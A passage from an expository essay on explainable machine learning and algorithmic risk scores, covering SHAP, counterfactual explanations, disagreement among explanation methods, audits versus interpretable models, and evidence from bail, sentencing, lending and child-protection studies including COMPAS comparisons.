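where n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds once the inputs in S are known. The first is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly those inputs come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount an input adds over every order in which someone could reveal the inputs.

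Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. For a particular person, both inputs are 1, and an unknown input counts as 0.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more.

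The proof does not specify how to handle an unknown input. SHAP usually replaces it with values from a comparison group and averages the model's outputs. Suppose that in the example everyone in the group has A equal to 1 and half of them have B equal to 1. The average output is then one half. Learning A does not change this average, so B gets all the credit for raising the output from one half to 1.

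The choice of comparison group also affects the reasons given to the refused applicant. On the lender's original scorecard, SHAP subtracts the group's average points from hers for each factor, so it can reproduce either of the comparisons that the CFPB accepts for credit notices. Debt use and length of history both count against her when she is compared with all applicants, but only debt use does when she is compared with those who barely passed.

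An exact calculation is slow because 20 inputs can form more than a million sets. The software therefore estimates the shares, often by assuming that the inputs are independent of one another. Debt use and payment history are rarely independent, so some of the calculations involve borrowers who are very unlikely to exist.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the person's data that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to follow the model's internal logic.

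To find one, a program searches for an altered file, x′, that minimises

**λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

Here x is the real file, y′ is the output the person needs, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The program raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and her co-authors suggest calculating d by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

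The refused applicant was 20 points short, and she could have gained those points on any of the scorecard's three lines. The typical variations below are invented.

| Change | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more points for payment history | 40 | 0.5 |
| 20 more points for debt use | 25 | 0.8 |
| 20 more points for length of history | 10 | 2.0 |

The smallest change by this measure is in payment history. That is poor advice for her next application, since she cannot undo an old late payment and the change in debt use would help her more. But a wrongly recorded late payment had lowered her score by exactly 20 points. An explanation that mentioned payment history would lead her to the error, while both of the CFPB's methods would have hidden it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful.

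They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. With a crude measure of distance, it proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although the students' real averages lay between 2.4 and 3.7. A better measure gave sensible answers. For the two black students in the example, the method reached an average prediction by raising their test scores and changing their race to white, which showed that the network was using race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

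### Whether an approximation can be an explanation

Rudin's main objection, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is that these explanations must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that always matched the black box would make it unnecessary, because the explanation would be the same model in a readable form. If the explanations match only 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the person who receives one can't tell whether hers is correct.

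An explanation can also mislead when its outputs match the model's, as with the postcode rule that imitated the lender's scorecard. In Rudin's example, a defendant might hear that a model rated him high risk because he is black, when it had used his age and criminal record but not his race. She would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

The argument is sound against a simple model offered as a stand-in for the whole black box, but weaker against more limited explanations. A counterfactual can be exactly true, since anyone with access to the model can run the altered file and see whether the decision changes. LIME is meant only to match the model near one case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well it does so and telling the user. LIME would also avoid the error about race if race were not among the model's inputs, because those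 are what it alters. Some versions of SHAP would not, because they estimate unknown inputs from the known ones, so an input the model doesn't use can get credit for being correlated with one it does.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* replies to Rudin that people rely on the reasons human experts give, even though these often do not match the mental process behind the judgement, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. But scientists have usually tested where an idealisation works and where it breaks down, so this comparison supports only post-hoc explanations that have also been tested. The comparison with experts is not very reassuring either, since an expert's stated reasons can be rationalisations.

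How much it matters that an explanation is approximate depends on what the person using it wants to know. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. A researcher studying a disease can use a rough account of a model to form a hypothesis, then test it against patient data. The refused applicant needs to know about the model itself, because its output determined the decision.

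### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into such conflicts. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy as a factor for refusal and another showed it as a factor against refusal.

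The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use a neural network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each input. They trained a network to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings from seven facts about each defendant. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a set of German loan applications with 20 inputs, and they usually disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

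Krishna and colleagues also showed people who worked with or studied these methods pairs of explanations for the same defendant. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show a range of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how common disagreement is. More worryingly, in 86% of responses about resolving conflicts, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

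Defenders reply, in part, that the methods measure different things. For the borrower at 95% of her credit limit, LIME may show that debt use hardly matters while SHAP ranks it first, and both can be right, because LIME estimates the effect of a small change and SHAP compares her with other people. This defence works for an analyst who knows the difference, but a borrower who receives a list headed "reasons" has no way of knowing which measurement it is based on.

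*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Agreement would make the explanations less confusing, but it would not prove them faithful, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### The explainer's interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that disagreement between explanations does the most harm when the people giving and receiving them want different things. A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant cannot use against it, and it can choose the method, the settings and the comparison group. On the German loan data, a common type of black box allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant, and the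 bank could truthfully give any of them.

Explanations can also vary with the choice of model. On a set of medical data, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random answers.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites research showing that a model's owner can also deceive people by making LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations, including innocent-looking ones for a model that discriminates. It proposes auditing the explanation methods by scoring their stability and faithfulness on the same model and data.

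Bordt and colleagues doubt that such checks are worth the trouble. An examiner has to be able to run the model to check an explanation, and someone who can run the model can test it for discrimination directly. Wachter and her co-authors largely agree, and they think large statistical studies are better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

But the refused applicant can't run the model, and a statistical study would not tell her what to correct in her file. A regulator could help her by prescribing the explanation method and the comparison group for every lender. Lenders would still choose their own models, but they could not pick whichever method gave a convenient answer. This would work even if the prescribed method were not the only correct one. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the model's owner any discretion must forbid black boxes,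 though they knew of no research on how interpretable models perform when the owner has something to hide.

They also accept that post-hoc explanations are useful where everyone shares a goal, as in debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. Their argument is therefore compatible with defending explanations in medicine. A doctor and the company that supplies her software both want the diagnosis to be right, whereas a borrower and a bank may disagree about whether to approve a loan.

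### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

If an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test. For SHAP, they calculated each input's contribution for many past cases. For each input, they sorted the cases into about 20 groups by that input's value and averaged its contributions within each group to get a curve. They then added the curves together to predict new cases, without any further fitting.

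They ran the test on 13 public datasets with four kinds of black box. For datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, these were some of the average results:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The SHAP explanations did contain information about the models. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, the rebuilt predictions matched the black box worse than a constant guess would have. Selbæk and Hammer think the results are some evidence against Rudin's view, because a user could keep the more accurate black box and still learn nearly as much from its explanations as from an additive model.

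Rudin could answer with the same numbers. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which a sum of separate curves can't express. The explanation therefore leaves out the part of the model that gives it this advantage. Someone satisfied with the curves could have used the additive model, which scored slightly higher than the SHAP predictor and needed no separate explanation.

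The datasets covered subjects such as spam, wine quality and medical diagnosis, but not lending or criminal justice. The researchers left out one credit dataset because most of its columns had only two possible values, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

The test is also a weak check on any one person's explanation, because each curve averages over many cases. Suppose two borrowers have the same debt use, but it adds eight percentage points to one's predicted risk and two to the other's because the rest of their files differ. If an explanation method swapped the two figures, both borrowers would receive false explanations, but the average would still be five, so the curve and the AUC would not change.

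Adding up the contributions would not expose the mistake. SHAP's contributions always sum to the difference between the prediction for that person and the average prediction, but invented figures could have the same total. Selbæk and Hammer make this point when they warn against a version of their test that uses only the totals.

### Other recent tests of faithfulness

Most tests of a single explanation change the inputs it ranks as important and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses one such test, scored from −1, where the explanation gets the inputs' importance backwards, to 1, where it matches the model's behaviour.

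Such scores mean little without a baseline. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP with randomly generated explanations. In one comparison, LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79 for faithfulness, but the random explanations scored 0.58. In another, LIME scored 0.66, SHAP 0.62 and the random explanations 0.56, and the margins of error overlapped.

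Results also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. On California house prices, LIME and SHAP each failed the faithfulness check 6% of the time. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Credit files also contain many correlated inputs, so the wine result is probably the better guide to lending.

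Some scores for judging explanations are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether six quality measures rated them lower than the intact versions. One common faithfulness score rated the intact explanation higher 98% of the time, and their own measure did so 97% of the time. Two measures that score explanations higher for concentrating on a few inputs rated the damaged version higher in about two thirds of comparisons.

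A good faithfulness score does not guarantee a useful explanation either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of SHAP on data that included credit and fraud cases. The versions differ in how they fill in unknown inputs. No version was best on every measure. The faithfulness scores did not predict which explanations people found clear, and no version made reviewers more accurate.

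The evidence is thinner for language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to rate features inside such a model, then altered the features. The ratings had a modest correlation, of 0.26 to 0.28, with how much each feature mattered, but no reliable relationship with the direction of its effect. Such an explanation could correctly identify a borrower's income as important without showing whether it had helped or hurt her.

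A lender that used a language model could also ask it why it refused an application. The answer would be another output of the model, not a record of how it reached the decision, so a fluent answer could cite debt use even if another factor had decided the outcome. The answer can't serve as an explanation on its own, but the lender can test it like any other stated reason, by lowering the debt figure and running the application again several times.

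## The case for judging systems by tested results

Anyone who checks an explanation by changing an input and rerunning the model is testing the model, so some people conclude that the explanation is unnecessary. In their view, a high-stakes system is acceptable if it makes few mistakes and treats groups fairly, and an audit can establish both without examining how the system works internally. ProPublica measured the error rates of COMPAS this way while the formula was secret.

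Medicine has long judged treatments by tested results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. A hospital that turns down an accurate black box for a readable model that misses more tumours harms its patients.

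Treating risk scores like drugs would also set a demanding standard, because a manufacturer has to test a drug in people, for a particular condition, before selling it. Few risk scores have been tested so thoroughly, so a regulator who applied the same rule would keep many of them out of court until someone had run a trial.

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri 2021) summarises a paper in which Maya Krishnan challenges the idea that black boxes are a problem in themselves. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are a poor guide to solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. A city worried that hiring software discriminates, for example, can measure selection rates, as New York City's bias audits do, without deciding whether the software is interpretable. The complaint about vagueness is partly fair,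 since Rudin offers no general definition of interpretability and there is no agreed limit on how many curves a person can read. But people can still use a vague word to distinguish clear cases, such as a three-rule list and a neural network.

### Whether people are black boxes too

Judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but people are often wrong about their own motives and may unknowingly make up a reason afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and therefore hold automated ones to an unrealistic standard. They accept that transparency matters, but object to some proposed rules on explanations.

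Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces this argument to two premises before opposing it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The second premise is easy to doubt, because if a judge and a risk score are equally opaque, that could be a reason to ask more of both. Wisconsin already requires a judge who has seen a COMPAS score to give independent reasons for the sentence, which a higher court can overturn.

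*Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, defends a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people in two kinds of situation. Scale also seems relevant, since a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she handles, whereas a fault in a widely sold credit model can harm everyone it scores. So does how easily the opacity can be removed. Human opacity may be unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse opacity in software that a company could easily remove, for example by publishing a scorecard.

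The comparison with human decision-makers is a better argument for testing. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A loan officer who turns away a black applicant can offer an innocent reason, and nobody can repeat the meeting with a white applicant to check it. If a model made the decision, an investigator can run both applications through it as often as needed and compare the results. This works only if the lender keeps its data and model and must hand them over, so the argument supports access for investigators as well as testing.

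### Audits as an alternative to simple models

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask when a regulator should limit lenders to models simple enough to understand completely. In their mathematical model, the lender and the regulator have somewhat different goals, and the regulator can take in only a short description of a complex model. The regulator can either ban complex models or allow them and reject any whose description looks bad.

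Banning complex models removes the conflict between the regulator and the lender but also makes predictions worse. Blattner and her co-authors prove that a ban can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between her ideal model and the lender's. That usually means that the two sides want very different things or that a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex one.

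They then used credit records to simulate a lender that trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 inputs. The regulator, who wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants, audited the model by running a regression that summarised its scores using a few inputs. In one version, she chose the inputs that best summarised the scores overall, and in the other, she chose those most closely related to differences between the groups.

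| Rule for the lender | Approval gap in favour of non-minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | About 3.5 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.9 |
| Complex model, audit aimed at group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple model also predicted default considerably worse than the audited complex ones. These results are good evidence that an audit works better when the examiner knows what to look for. They are weaker evidence against interpretable models, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few inputs. An Explainable Boosting Machine might have predicted much better. The theory favours audits only when the conflict of interest is limited. Blattner and colleagues would therefore agree with Rudin in some cases, such as when a vendor's profits depend on mistakes that the public wants to prevent.

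### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that a black box can outperform human judges comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 bail cases from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The researchers trained boosted trees to predict that risk from age, the current charge and the criminal record, then compared the model's ranking with the judges' decisions. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest.

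The researchers simulated a policy of jailing people in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The simulated policies could also reduce racial disparities in jailing.

These figures depend on whether jailed defendants would have come to court if released, which nobody could observe. The researchers could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, but a judge may have noticed something that wasn't in the file, such as a family waiting in the courtroom.

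To avoid part of this problem, the researchers compared judges who hear similar cases but differ in leniency. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 75. The later behaviour of all 83 is on record, so the researchers could let the model choose eight of them to jail and compare the remaining 75 with the 75 whom the stricter judges released. The model did better on this test too, and the comparison required no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the test covers only cases in which the model is stricter than a lenient judge. It cannot show what would happen if the model released people whom every judge had jailed, and the large cut in jailing depends on such releases.

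The simulation also gave the model the final decision, whereas real courts show a score to a judge who can ignore it.

### What a test can miss

An audit measures how often a system is wrong but does not identify the people it is wrong about. Suppose a lender shows that its model is right about 95% of applicants. An applicant among the other 5% can't point to a false entry or an overlooked fact, and the lender can answer her complaint by citing the 95% figure. Even if an audit had found COMPAS highly accurate across New York's prisons, Glenn Rodríguez's form would still have contained the wrong tick.

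The data for a good test may not exist either. A mortgage can take years to go bad, lenders never see how refused applicants would have repaid, and arrests are an imperfect guide to offending.

The pneumonia model is a harder case for supporters of testing. A test on more hospital records would have confirmed its prediction that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Supporters can reply that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed that care. They would approve a system only for the exact use in which it was tested.

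That is sensible, but testing the new use could have required sending asthma patients home. Because the rule was readable, people saw the danger before anyone took that risk.

### Experiments with clear and hidden models

Rudin's case for interpretable models assumes that people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

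Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the predicted price. For almost every apartment, all participants saw the same prediction, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

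In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, people's adjustments made their estimates less accurate than the model's own predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full amount for every bathroom and badly overpriced it. On average, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though they should have been well placed to notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

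In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected less of the error when they weren't warned, but the researchers found no significant difference between the clear and hidden models when people were warned.

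These experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that showing people a model's weights automatically helps them catch its mistakes, but weaker evidence about courts and banks. The participants were members of the public with no training in valuing property and little at stake, and the model was a single linear regression. A loan officer who used the same scorecard for years might learn where it fails. The harm also came from a few very unusual apartments, and a warning removed it.

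Explanations of black boxes have had similarly disappointing results. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, no version of SHAP made the reviewers more accurate. Even without an explanation, people may follow a model when they should not. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a system meant to help pathologists tell types of liver cancer apart. They became more accurate when its prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

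### An open score in a Wisconsin court

The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score for people awaiting trial. Unlike COMPAS, it is not secret. It uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes its scoring as highly transparent and interpretable. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that court commissioners, who make the first decision after an arrest, do not have to follow the recommendation.

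Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the score in what was apparently the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, commissioners saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. In the other half, they decided without them. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. This is what happened to defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime:

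| Decision | Score shown | Score not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a cash payment | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The change in decisions had no measurable effect on outcomes. Across all cases, 28% of defendants committed new offences when the commissioner saw the score, and 27% did when the commissioner did not. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

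Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, since people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. Second, bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the commissioner's decision could change the conduct of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect score could have achieved little.

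### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

A trial can measure some mistakes that were invisible in New York. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from interim data for the Dane County trial. It counted a cash bail decision as a mistake if the person would have committed no new crime when released without cash bail. Randomisation shows whether the number of these mistakes rose or fell, even though nobody can identify the individual people affected.

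Suppose the court holds 1,000 hearings with the score and 1,000 without it. Because chance decides which hearings get the score, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Without the score, the court releases 600 of these people. With the score, it releases 580. Whatever the total number is, the score must have led to cash bail for 20 more people who did not need it. In symbols:

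**FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁**

FP is the share of all cases in which the court imposed unnecessary cash bail. TN is the share in which it released someone without cash bail and the person committed no new crime. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for hearings with and without the score. The records show both quantities on the right, so the researchers can calculate the difference on the left.

In the real data, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the proportion of wrong decisions did not change significantly. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The judge clearly did better than the score if an unnecessary bail decision is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing a person who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was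 better.

A complex model appeared to do better than judges in New York, while a simple score appeared to do worse than a judge in Dane County. The two studies used different outcomes and methods, so comparing them does not show how much performance is lost by using a simpler model. Ben-Michael and colleagues also stress that their Dane County results come from interim data.

The trial compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, so it could not show whether making the formula public helped or hurt. But it is good evidence that a public formula does not guarantee better decisions. A commissioner could have understood every step of the calculation and still gained little from a score that predicted poorly.

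### Risk scores in other courts and agencies

Albright used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of advice. Judges there already received predictions of whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for defendants whose predicted risk was low enough. Judges' decisions changed even though the predictions did not, so the advice had an effect beyond any information in the score.

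The effect of a new policy can also fade. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that Kentucky's reform brought only a small increase in releases, which shrank as judges returned to their old habits. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025), Sloan, Naufal and Caspers studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* explains that most places cannot require judges to follow the instruments' recommendations, and judges often ignore them.

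Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that high risk scores in Virginia led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, without a clear fall in reoffending. Judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who get high scores because young people reoffend more often. Many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes, so their decisions to disregard the scores may reflect a different view of what a sentence is for rather than a prediction error. This ambiguity is less of a problem for the New York study, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates.

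Judges may also respond differently to the same kind of information depending on the defendant. In an experiment described in the bias checklist, judges read about a defendant's crime, record and background, and some also saw an estimated risk of reoffending. Seeing the estimate reduced the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but increased it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. An audit of the score alone would miss this effect, because the disparity arose when judges used the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and reports that they used scores strategically to manage conflicting pressures.

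A more recent trial had better results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals to child-protection services in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. The score reduced later referrals for maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

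The supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer attention, and a ranking is useful for that. They could also offer services that might prevent harm, whereas bail in Dane County probably changed few people's behaviour. These differences may explain why one trial succeeded and the other did not. Neither trial tested whether officials did better when they could see how a score worked.

### Decision-makers, affected people and outside examiners

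Most of this evidence concerns decision-makers, who must handle many cases quickly. They need to know when to overrule a model, and seeing its weights has not reliably helped them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and showing the weights only on request. A loan officer could estimate an applicant's risk from her file before seeing the software's score.

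The person affected by a decision has only one case to understand and a strong reason to study it. The apartment experiments are mildly encouraging for an applicant who plans to try again, because she needs to predict the lender's answer, and participants were best at predicting the output of a short, clear model. However, the participants had practised on ten apartments, and an applicant may see only one refusal. The experiments also did not test whether people can find a false entry in their own records. The better evidence on that comes from people such as Rodríguez, who found the wrong answer on his form without seeing the formula.

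An outside examiner has more time and can look for faults across thousands of cases, and openness makes those faults easier to find. In the apartment study, for example, the researchers could see that their model gave bathrooms too much weight, so they chose a three-bathroom apartment as a test case. They write that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. But showing participants the same weights made them more likely to be misled by the model's error.

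## Whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The audits that Blattner and colleagues favour make most sense where simple models predict worse. Both positions therefore depend on the size of the accuracy gap, which varies by field. Researchers have found almost no gap in predicting reoffending. The size of the gap is disputed in lending, and no interpretable model comes close to the best black boxes at reading free text.

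### Short rules against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues compared their short rule lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's Broward County data. They trained a list on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both results varied by nearly two percentage points from one tenth to the next, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. The lists also had a small advantage because they were trained on Broward County's own records.

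Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with untrained people recruited online (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). They took 1,000 defendants from the same file. Each participant read 50 short descriptions, which gave a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and guessed whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant. The majority judged 67% of the defendants correctly and COMPAS 65.2%, a statistical tie. Individuals were less reliable than the group. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reanalysed the data and found that the worst participant was right 38% of the time and the best 80%.

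Dressel and Farid's simple models matter more for this dispute than their human raters do. A logistic regression on the same seven facts was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Dressel and Farid then cut the inputs to two, age and number of previous convictions, and that version was 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

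Equivant, which sells COMPAS, replied that the researchers had probably developed and tested the two-input model on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, and that they had not tested it on an outside sample. The first objection is weak, since a formula with two weights can hardly overfit data on thousands of people. A later study trained a similar model on 6,214 of the defendants and tested it on the other 1,000, where it was 68% accurate. The second objection is fair, because all the defendants came from one county.

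The company added that a tie reflected well on COMPAS, whose AUC of about 0.70 meets the usual standard for such tools. Even if so, a court choosing between two equally accurate scores still needs a reason to accept the secret one.

All these percentages come from the file that Barenstein later found to contain too many recidivists. In the corrected file, 36% of defendants had a new arrest, so predicting no arrest for everyone would be right 64% of the time, while COMPAS would be right about 66% of the time. A tie in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well either model separates risky people from safe ones.

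### When formulas beat people

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the Dartmouth experiment and extended it to three other sets of cases, with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression.

The original design had helped the human raters in two ways. They learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. They also saw only a few facts, nearly all of them good predictors, whereas a real case file also contains victim statements, family history and much else that may distract the reader. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues had made both criticisms in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*.

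Feedback made the most difference when few people reoffended. Only 11% of the Broward defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime. Participants who got feedback were right about violent crime 83% of the time, and those who got none were right 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS and the logistic regression both reached 89%, which is also the score for predicting no violent arrest for anyone.

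The ranking results are more informative. For two groups of offenders outside Broward County, Lin and colleagues added ten more facts to each description, about things like work, friends and drinking. The extra facts improved the logistic regression's ranking but barely improved people's. In one of these groups, 9% went back to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with 74% for the half rated riskiest by an existing risk tool, the LSI-R, and 80% for the logistic regression. A half picked at random would have included 50%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested the new findings.

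This is good evidence for using a formula instead of unaided judgement, but it doesn't support using a black box, because the formula that did best was a logistic regression simple enough for a court to print on a sheet of paper.

### Better black boxes for recidivism

COMPAS is a fairly weak benchmark, so matching it does not prove that an interpretable model can match the best black box. Bansak's reanalysis comes closer to a proper test because it compares logistic regression with boosted trees on the same seven facts. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a new offence, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

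| Method | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
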